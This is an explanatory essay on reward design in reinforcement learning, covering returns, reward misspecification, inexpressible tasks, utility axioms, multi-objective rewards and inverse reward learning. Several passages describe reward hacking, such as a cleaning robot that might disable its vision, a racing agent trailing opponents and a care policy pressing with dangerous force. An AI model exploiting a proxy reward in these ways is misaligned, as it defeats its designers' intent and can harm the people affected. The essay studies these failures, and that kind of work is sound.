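# Specifying and quantifying reward for artificial agents: why reward design is harder than reward maximisation

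## What a reward function is and what designing one involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns, by trial and error, to make a number as large as possible. The program is called the agent, the number is the reward, and whatever the agent acts on (a board game, a simulated road, a real kitchen) is its environment. Before learning can start, somebody has to write the reward function, which is the rule that determines what earns reward and how much. Writing this rule is called reward design.

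Research in the field has focused mostly on how agents learn from a reward, rather than on how to design one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that the standard textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure already exists.

### States, actions and returns

An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of the environment, which for a robot might include its position, its speed and what it is carrying, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function assigns the step a single number, which may be positive, negative or zero. The usual mathematical model of this process is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the latest step.

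The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning consists of changing the policy. The yardstick is the return, the total reward collected over time. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in the standard form:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$ a late reward counts in full, while with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. Because outcomes are partly random, the same policy can produce different returns on different tries. Algorithms are therefore designed to maximise the expected return $J(\pi)$, which is the average return of a policy $\pi$ over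 many tries.

### Choosing the reward and maximising it

A designer chooses the reward function, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) distinguishes between the question of where the reward comes from and "the RL Problem" of maximising a reward efficiently once it exists. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) calls these two tasks the "What?" and the "How?".

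The designer's job has two stages, which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe through two characters in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who will pursue whatever reward he gets. Alice must settle what the task is and then express it as numbers that will lead Bob to do it, and she can go wrong at either stage.

*MLREF* (2026), a paper on generating reward functions with language models, states the design problem formally:

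$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(\pi_R)$$

In this formula, $\pi_R$ is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm produces when it trains on reward function $R$, and $F$ is a "fitness function" that scores how well the policy performs the task. The designer wants the $R$ whose policy scores best. Benchmarks come with an $F$, but elsewhere the designer may not have one, and then the formula describes the problem without helping much to solve it.

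The choice of $R$ can greatly affect how well an agent learns a task, even when nothing else changes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed a check for errors. The same algorithm then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

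### The price of a spill

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a desk. Its designer gives it +10 for delivering the cup, −1 for every step it takes, and −*x* for a spill. A fast route takes 4 steps and has a 20% chance of a spill. A slow route takes 9 steps and never causes one. If the robot delivers the cup (perhaps a little emptier) in every case, and there is no discounting, the expected returns are:

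- fast route: 10 − 4 − 0.2*x* = 6 − 0.2*x*
- slow route: 10 − 9 = 1

The two are equal when *x* = 25.

| Penalty for a spill (*x*) | Return, fast route | Return, slow route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | fast |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | fast |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 60 | −6 | 1 | slow |

Maximising reward is easy here. A learning algorithm that knew nothing about the building could try both routes many times, average the returns and find the best route for any value of *x*. But no number of trips will reveal what *x* should be. The robot can measure that the fast route causes a spill one time in five, but how bad a spill is depends on the carpet, who has to clean it, and how much the person at the desk minds waiting. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) make the same complaint about household robots in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, where they say that "putting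 a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is hard.

The designer also chooses the discount factor, and that choice can affect which route is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and with the delivery reward and any spill penalty both given on the last step, the best route changes at about *x* = 39 instead of 25.

Knox and colleagues ran much the same calculation on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. For each reward function they looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

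$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

This is the cup calculation run backwards. The penalty is known, and the unknown is how much risk it makes worthwhile. Nine reward functions contained enough detail for the sum. Seven of them gave a higher return to the drive that crashed than to the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would still have favoured deploying a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it.)

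Light penalties have a practical defence. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, the algorithm may correctly learn that the car should never move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then part of the training method, while the task itself should keep the true one. That seems right, though the designer has to know the true value.

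### When the reward and the intention differ

Suppose the people in the office would, after careful reflection, set the penalty for a spill at 60. That penalty is part of the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The reward function used in training is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification.

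Misspecification can be harmless. A designer who sets *x* to 30 instead of 60 halves the penalty for a spill, but the robot still takes the slow route because both values are above 25. If the designer forgets about spills, *x* is in effect 0. The fast route then has a proxy return of 6, compared with 1 for the slow route, so the algorithm selects it even though its return under the true objective is −6. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective.

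Usage varies somewhat. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, reserve the term for cases where the objective has an easy solution that satisfies its letter and defeats its purpose. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it detects no mess, and which might therefore disable its own vision. They would file the forgotten spill under a separate heading, "negative side effects". The broader meaning, which covers both, is the one that Skalse and colleagues made precise. In their definition, two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

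$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

This means that some change of policy raises the return on one reward function and lowers it on the other. Switching from the slow route to the fast one does this for the robot with *x* = 0 and a true cost of 60.

That definition concerns what could happen, whereas *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test of what has happened. Under this test, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The result therefore depends on the base policy. If the office's previous robot took the slow route, with a true return of 1, the new robot is hacking its reward, because its true return is −6. If the previous robot took the fast route and spilled half the time, with a true return of −24, the new robot is an improvement and is not hacking its reward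 by this test, even though the proxy is equally wrong in both cases.

Mathewson discusses Sony's racing agent for the game *Gran Turismo*, which was rewarded for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow any opponent that was fast enough, because following earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The designers wanted it to win, so they added a reward for overtaking. The term "reward hacking" is still used for cases like this, though Knox and colleagues reasonably object that it unfairly blames the agent for correctly maximising a flawed function.

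### Poorly specified environments

A reward function that works in the situations its designer had in mind may fail in others. In the harmless mistake above, the designer set the spill penalty *x* to 30 when the correct value was 60. Suppose the robot moves to a building with smoother floors, where the fast route causes a spill only 10% of the time. The fast route's proxy return is now 6 − 3 = 3, which is higher than the slow route's 1. With the correct penalty, its return would be 6 − 6 = 0, so the unchanged reward function now favours the wrong route.

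Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give a more dramatic version. An engineer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and bases its reward on the output of a program that recognises types of terrain. When the robot meets lava, which the program was never trained on, the output is meaningless. The reward for that patch of ground is then arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. They propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the environments she had considered, and planning cautiously everywhere else.

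Even a clear goal can need different reward values in different environments. In an example from Littman and colleagues, the goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a target without ever touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state once and then reaches the target. The other is riskier. It normally avoids bad states, but with probability *p* it leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The risky action is the right choice because the first action never meets the goal. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of +1 at the target, any penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state produces the right choice when *p* = 0.1. No penalty does when *p* = 0.3, because the penalty adds up at every step the agent is stuck, and raising it makes the risky action look even worse by comparison.

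The other gap in a specification is an effect that the reward function leaves out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so going through it is the better policy if that saves even a little time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything it could damage.

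*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this problem into a small test. The agent can push a box, but it earns reward only for reaching a goal. A separate performance score starts from the reward and subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall, or 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot undo those moves. The researchers could write that score because they had built the whole world and knew what could go wrong in it. Designers usually lack that knowledge outside such tests because, as Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world."

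### What "harder" means

For some of the field's best-known results, designing the reward took less work than maximising it, so the claim that design is harder can't simply mean that it takes more work. The program that mastered Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Its designers had to choose a scoring rule, since the rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases, but they could describe the reward in two sentences. Maximising it required deep neural networks and a great deal of search.

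The important difference between maximising reward and designing it is how the result can be checked. To compare two policies under one reward function, a researcher can run both and see which has the higher average return. The algorithm may never find the best policy, but its progress can be measured. Two competing reward functions can't be compared this way. They can only be checked against the designer's intention, which may be incomplete. The people in the office, for example, may never have thought about how much a spill matters until they saw one. Leike and colleagues write that users have only an "implicit understanding" of what they want. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function conforms to the interests of the people it affects. Designers commonly judge a reward function by training an agent and watching what it does.

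People agree more on some opinions of this kind than on others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each task was complete and whether the robot had done it naturally, in the way they expected. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters is a very small sample, but on some tasks their judgement was clear. Nine of 67 policies trained to control a humanoid body earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much. Force is hard to see on video, and in a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

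Leike and colleagues, however, assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, instead of writing a formula, a designer could collect people's judgements and use them to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how people would rate an outcome and uses that prediction as the reward. This would make design easier wherever people can recognise good behaviour. It would help less with the patient's arm, unless the judges could also see the force.

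Whether design is harder in this sense depends on three questions:

- Can a designer write any goal as a reward function, as the field's "reward hypothesis" holds?
- What happens when an algorithm pursues an imperfect reward hard?
- Can anyone measure satisfaction or achievement well enough to use the measurement as a reward?

The last question arises even for a designer who knows exactly what she wants. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, define a human-aligned reward function as one that ranks courses of behaviour in the same order as a given set of human preferences. They point out that an aim such as "maximize happiness" is usually impossible to measure directly, so the designer has to reward something measurable instead. In their driving example, they represent the aim of reducing passengers' discomfort with a single number for passenger satisfaction.

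## Theory: translating between a person's goals and a reward

Even a designer who could measure everything she cared about would need a goal that a reward function can express. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed this way. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed it in 2004, and the computer scientist Michael Littman gave his version in 2017. In the wording that Abel and colleagues quote, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

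A designer who can't translate her goal into a reward could instead watch what people do, or ask them to choose between outcomes, and look for the reward that explains their behaviour. There are mathematical theories of both translating goals into rewards and inferring rewards from behaviour, and both tasks face obstacles.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues, whose designer Alice has to convey a task to the learning agent Bob, consider three ways in which Alice might define the task:

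- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all get the same return and every other policy gets less. It expresses an ordering of policies if their returns follow that ordering. Abel and colleagues proved that, under each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

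The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. An example is a robot that visits two doors in turn at night and either locks each one or leaves it open. The state is the door the robot is at. The reward is $a$ for locking the first door and $b$ for leaving it open, and $c$ and $d$ for the same actions at the second door.

| Policy | Return over one round |
|---|---|
| lock both doors | $a + \gamma c$ |
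| lock only the first | $a + \gamma d$ |
| lock only the second | $b + \gamma c$ |
| lock neither | $b + \gamma d$ |

The returns for "both" and "neither" add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$. So do the returns for "only the first" and "only the second", whatever numbers the designer picks. (Further rounds multiply all four returns by the same factor, so they change nothing.)

Suppose the owner wants at least one door locked and has no other preference. The three policies that lock at least one door should then tie for best. But if each of them has a return of 10, "lock neither" must also have a return of 10 because the sums are equal, so a robot that leaves both doors unlocked would also maximise its reward.

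The owner can solve this by no longer requiring the acceptable policies to tie. A reward of 1 for each locked door puts all three above the unacceptable one, but it also adds a preference for locking both doors that she never had. If she wants exactly one door locked, no reward works. Both single-lock policies would need higher returns than "both" and "neither", which is impossible because the two pairs of returns have equal sums.

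The same difficulty arises when a robot must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The right move depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account. The designer can fix this by enlarging the state. If the state at the second door includes whether the first is locked, the designer can reward the correct combination. The theorem therefore limits what a reward function can express with a given description of the state. Enlarging the description has a drawback, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

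Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward function, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, though, so this is weak evidence of how often a real designer would have a goal that no reward function can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as a claim that every finite environment contains an inexpressible task. The original proof doesn't establish that claim, and it is false for an environment with a single state, where rewarding the acceptable actions always works.

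When a suitable reward function exists, an algorithm can find it. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. If the environment is fully known, the weights are too, so each requirement that one policy must beat another becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. To limit the number of inequalities, the algorithm compares acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state.

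Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A learner given the algorithm's reward quickly found one of them, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

This solves the problem of turning a complete specification into numbers. The designer must still supply the specification, and even an environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million policies to sort. She must also know which environment the agent will operate in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

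### From preferences to numbers

Defining a goal as a set of policies ties it to one environment. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since outcomes are partly random, the person must also have preferences between gambles on histories. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on such preferences in the 1940s:

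- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

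Anyone whose preferences meet all four has a utility function, a rule that gives each history a number so that the better gamble always has the higher expected number. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build one using continuity. Suppose the coffee robot has three possible outcomes: the cup arrives, the robot stays in the kitchen, or the whole cup spills on the carpet. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of staying is the chance of success that would make sending the robot exactly as good as leaving it in the kitchen. If that chance is 90%, staying has a utility of 0.9. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we can rescale the utilities to make arrival worth +10 and staying worth 0, which makes the spill worth −90.

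The theory therefore offers a way to assign a number to a spill, provided that the person can answer the question and would answer related questions consistently. It also explains Abel and Ho's point that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, since each number gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole set of numbers represents.

A utility function scores a complete history, while a reward arrives step by step. The designer could define each reward as the change in utility that the latest step brings, but calculating that change may require a record of everything that came before. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by the future $A$, and $\sim$ for indifference. For every step there must be a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$:

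$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Each side is a gamble with the probabilities shown. Taking expected utilities and rearranging gives something easier to read:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can never reverse their order. It follows that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ is the same number for every future $A$. Call that number $r(t)$, and for any history $h$:

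$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward of this form exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions.

The owner who wants exactly one door locked violates the fifth. She prefers the second door open if the first is locked, and locked if the first is open, so the earlier step reverses her preference. Some attitudes to risk also violate it. For example, an agent might receive 0 or 1 at random and then choose between a further 0 and a further 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers. Here too, the problem is solved by enlarging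 the state, in this case to include what the agent received.

Under the theorem, whether the reward hypothesis holds for people depends on whether their goals meet the five conditions. Psychologists have found that human choices violate the original four in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people may choose badly and still have coherent goals. The reply is fair, but some goals that look reasonable on reflection also fail to meet the conditions.

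### Goods that people cannot compare

Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) tests this requirement with examples inspired by the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that resist comparison. A person may have no view on how happiness compares with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast.

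Philosophers have a standard way to tell indifference from having no view. Suppose someone can't say whether the walk or the breakfast is better, and the breakfast is then improved with slightly nicer jam. If the two options had been exactly equal, the improved breakfast would be better than the walk. Many people would still be unable to say which is better, which suggests that the options were never equal. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

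A robot has to do something, so somebody must rank its options, but the reward then records a decision that the designer made. In the theory, it was supposed to record a preference that already existed. Chang observes that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or in mass, but not simply greater. A hospital could decide that its care robot exists to prevent falls, and then weigh a patient's privacy against her safety with that purpose in mind. The hospital would have done much of the reward design before anyone assigned a number.

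Independence rules out the common instruction to do as well as possible while keeping some average within a limit, such as a robot spilling no more than one cup in a hundred. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent should earn as much as it can while its average safety score stays at 0 or above. Plan A earns an average of 0.5 with a safety score of 0. Plan B earns 1 with a safety score of −1, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Suppose a coin toss then decides whether the agent carries out its plan or takes a very safe option that earns 0 and scores +1. A now earns an average of 0.25 and B earns 0.5, and both stay within the limit, so B is better. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

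Continuity fails if one outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any risk of it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this condition "Safety First". No finite penalty can express it. If the coffee robot loses a million points for a spill, the fast route still has the higher return whenever the chance of a spill is below five in a million. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that each gamble still has a utility without continuity, but that utility is a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. For a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent compares gambles on safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

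This is the clearest example of a goal that one number can't capture, though few people hold it literally. A robot that followed it would accept any delay to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, and would consider ordinary reward only when two plans were exactly equally safe, which rarely happens in practice. In one known building, a large enough penalty leads to the same route, but no penalty is large enough for every possible building.

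### One number or several

People often confuse the reward hypothesis with a different claim from *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021). The paper proposes that the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, planning and language, arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a complex world. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might be enough to produce these abilities. To collect many pebbles, an agent may need to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

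"Reward is enough" argues that a single number (a scalar) can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk, and that people's feedback can supply a reward for goals that nobody can define in advance. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on these claims, suggests that very different rewards would produce similar abilities. If that is right, a poor choice of reward won't stop an agent from becoming capable, which makes the choice more important.

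Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, compare the pebble collector to the well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that an agent should receive a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective. Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three routes have these scores:

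| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Someone who needs at least 3 on each measure would choose C. But for any two weights that add up to 1, A or B scores at least 5 while C scores 4, so no choice of weights would make the agent choose C.

A scalar reward need not be a weighted sum, however. The designer could reward the agent at the end of each trip with the lower of the two scores, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe the drawbacks of this kind of solution in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The reward comes only at the end, so learning is slow, and the agent may need to keep running totals as part of its state. The agent also can't optimise a function of its long-run averages. By alternating between A and B it would average 5 on both measures, which is better than C for someone who cares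 only about averages and worse for someone who cares about every trip.

With a vector reward, the agent learns how each route scores on each measure, and a separate utility function combines the scores. If priorities change, the designer can change that function without retraining the agent from scratch. The agent can also report the trade-off behind a decision. The three authors concede that these methods need more computation and account for less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. They also report Sutton's opposite view, from 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem."

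For trade-offs within a single trip, the choice between scalar and vector rewards is mostly a matter of convenience, since the designer can always score the whole trip with one number and give that as the reward at the end. Absolute priorities and limits on averages are exceptions. In either approach, somebody has to decide how much speed is worth how much safety and write that as a function. Vector rewards keep that judgement visible and easy to revise, but they don't determine what it should be.

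### Reading a reward from behaviour

A person who can't state the trade-off may still reveal it through her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave an early formulation of the problem in 2000, hoped to model how people and animals learn and to obtain rewards for artificial agents.

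The first obstacle is that some reward functions fit any behaviour. If every action earns zero, all policies have the same return, so all of them are optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward in a process that never ends. The same behaviour can also fit many less trivial rewards. Someone who always carries her coffee by the slow route, when the fast one has a 20% chance of a spill, acts as if the penalty *x* is more than 25, but her choice is as consistent with a penalty of 26 as with one of 26,000.

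To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell favoured the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This rule excludes the zero reward, since its margin is zero. But the slow route's margin over the fast one is 0.2*x* − 5, which grows with the penalty *x*. If the analyst caps the penalty at 100, the rule selects 100, even though the observed behaviour supports that figure no more than it supports 30.

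Some changes to a reward are impossible to detect from behaviour in a given environment. Suppose the robot gets an extra 5 points on entering a corridor and loses 5 on leaving it. Without discounting, every trip that starts and ends outside the corridor has the same total as before. The general version gives each state $s$ a "potential" $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

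where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is useful for reward shaping, in which designers add reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning, because it lets them do so without changing the task. For anyone trying to recover a reward, it means that infinitely many candidates fit equally well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a fixed starting point and environment and a standard model of noisy behaviour, the ambiguity consists of exactly these changes plus any change to situations that never occur.

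### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the person is competent. Now suppose she takes the fast route every morning and often spills her coffee. She may not mind spills, or she may hate them and underestimate the risk. A robot helping her should behave very differently in each case, but her choice of route fits both explanations.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this precise in 2018, in a paper called *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever process, mistakes included, turns her reward into her policy: $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$. At least three absurd pairs always fit:

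- a perfect planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does
- a perfectly perverse planner that minimises reward, with a penalty for doing exactly what she does
- a planner that ignores reward and simply outputs her policy, with a reward of zero everywhere

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't eliminate the absurd pairs. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour is enough to compute her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd pair consists of that shortest program and a few extra lines, which puts it within a small constant of the simplest explanation possible. The true account of her values and biases may be considerably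 longer, because it contains information that her behaviour doesn't reveal.

People can infer each other's goals in everyday life because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. An analyst could write those assumptions into the programming language, so that realistic psychology becomes short to describe. The inference might then succeed, but the analyst would have supplied information that more data about the same behaviour would not have provided.

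### Assumptions that narrow the answer

The most common added assumption is a specific model of mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, a person chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return she can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfection. Under the usual axioms such randomness looks irrational, but *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from preferences by applying independence only to chance events in the environment. This makes the model more respectable as theory, though it is still an empirical question whether people make mistakes in this way.

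With this model, the analyst can learn from occasional lapses. Suppose the coffee carrier takes the slow route 73% of the time and the fast route 27%. With $\beta = 1$, those frequencies mean that the slow route is better by 1 point, so 0.2*x* − 5 = 1 and the penalty is 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, which describes a much more careless person, the difference must be 10 points and the penalty is 75. The analyst now has an exact penalty instead of a range, but it depends on the value of $\beta$ that she assumed.

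Even with the noise fully specified, the potentials remain. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that fit a policy. Leaving out the time subscripts, and with $\beta = 1$, it is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

where $\nu$ can be any function of the state. Setting $\nu$ to zero leaves $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, a reward for doing whatever the person usually does. It fits her behaviour perfectly and offers no insight into what she wants.

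Researchers narrow this set in several ways. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers two conventions that single out one reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Econometricians typically fix the reward of a reference action. If waiting leaves the robot where it is and earns zero in every state, and the discount factor is below 1, any non-zero potential would change the reward for waiting, so the potential must be zero. However, this assumes that waiting in a burning room is as good as waiting in a safe one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects one representative by least squares, which gives statisticians a definite target to estimate without implying that the person has that particular reward in mind. *Efficient Reward Identification* explores assumptions about the reward's structure,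 such as that it is zero in most situations.

Watching the same person in different environments adds evidence about her reward. If the coffee carrier still takes the slow route when the fast one has a 10% chance of a spill, but switches to the fast one at 5%, her penalty for a spill must be between 50 and 100. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that unlimited feedback from one environment may still leave a reward that fails in another, and that some environments reveal more about the reward than others. In its example of two grids with different layouts, lessons in one recover a reward that works in both, while lessons in the other do not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice* cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, the reward will transfer to new environments even when the analyst can't identify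 it completely.

These results make inverse reinforcement learning much more practical, but most of them assume that the form of the person's mistakes is already known. They don't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, which arises when that form is unknown.

### Choices between pairs

Asking someone to compare two outcomes avoids some of these difficulties, because she no longer has to be able to produce the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each outcome a score $r$ and assumes that

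$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. An algorithm adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, and the fitted scores can serve as a reward model.

If people choose a clean delivery over a late one 73% of the time, the model puts the two about 1 point apart. If they choose it 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2 points. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Choice data can also show that the model is wrong. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C about 88% of the time.

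The sizes of these differences come entirely from disagreement and inconsistency. If everyone prefers a dry carpet to a wet one and a living patient to a dead one, their choices do not show that the second difference is larger. In both cases, the gap between the fitted scores would grow without limit unless the algorithm restricted it. The model also cannot distinguish one person who wavers from a crowd with firm and opposite views. If 60% of people strongly favour one outcome and 40% strongly favour the other, the fitted difference is 0.4 points, a mild preference that nobody holds. Whether choices or ratings can reveal how strongly people feel is a question for the survey research on satisfaction.

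### A written reward as evidence

The two directions meet in inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for cases like the robot and the lava. To use the written reward as evidence, they assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If $\tilde{r}$ is the reward she wrote, $r^*$ is the one she would have wanted, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the policy that $\tilde{r}$ produces in that environment, then

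$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta J^*(\tilde{\pi})}$$

where $J^*$ is the expected return measured by $r^*$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then turns this into a probability for each candidate $r^*$.

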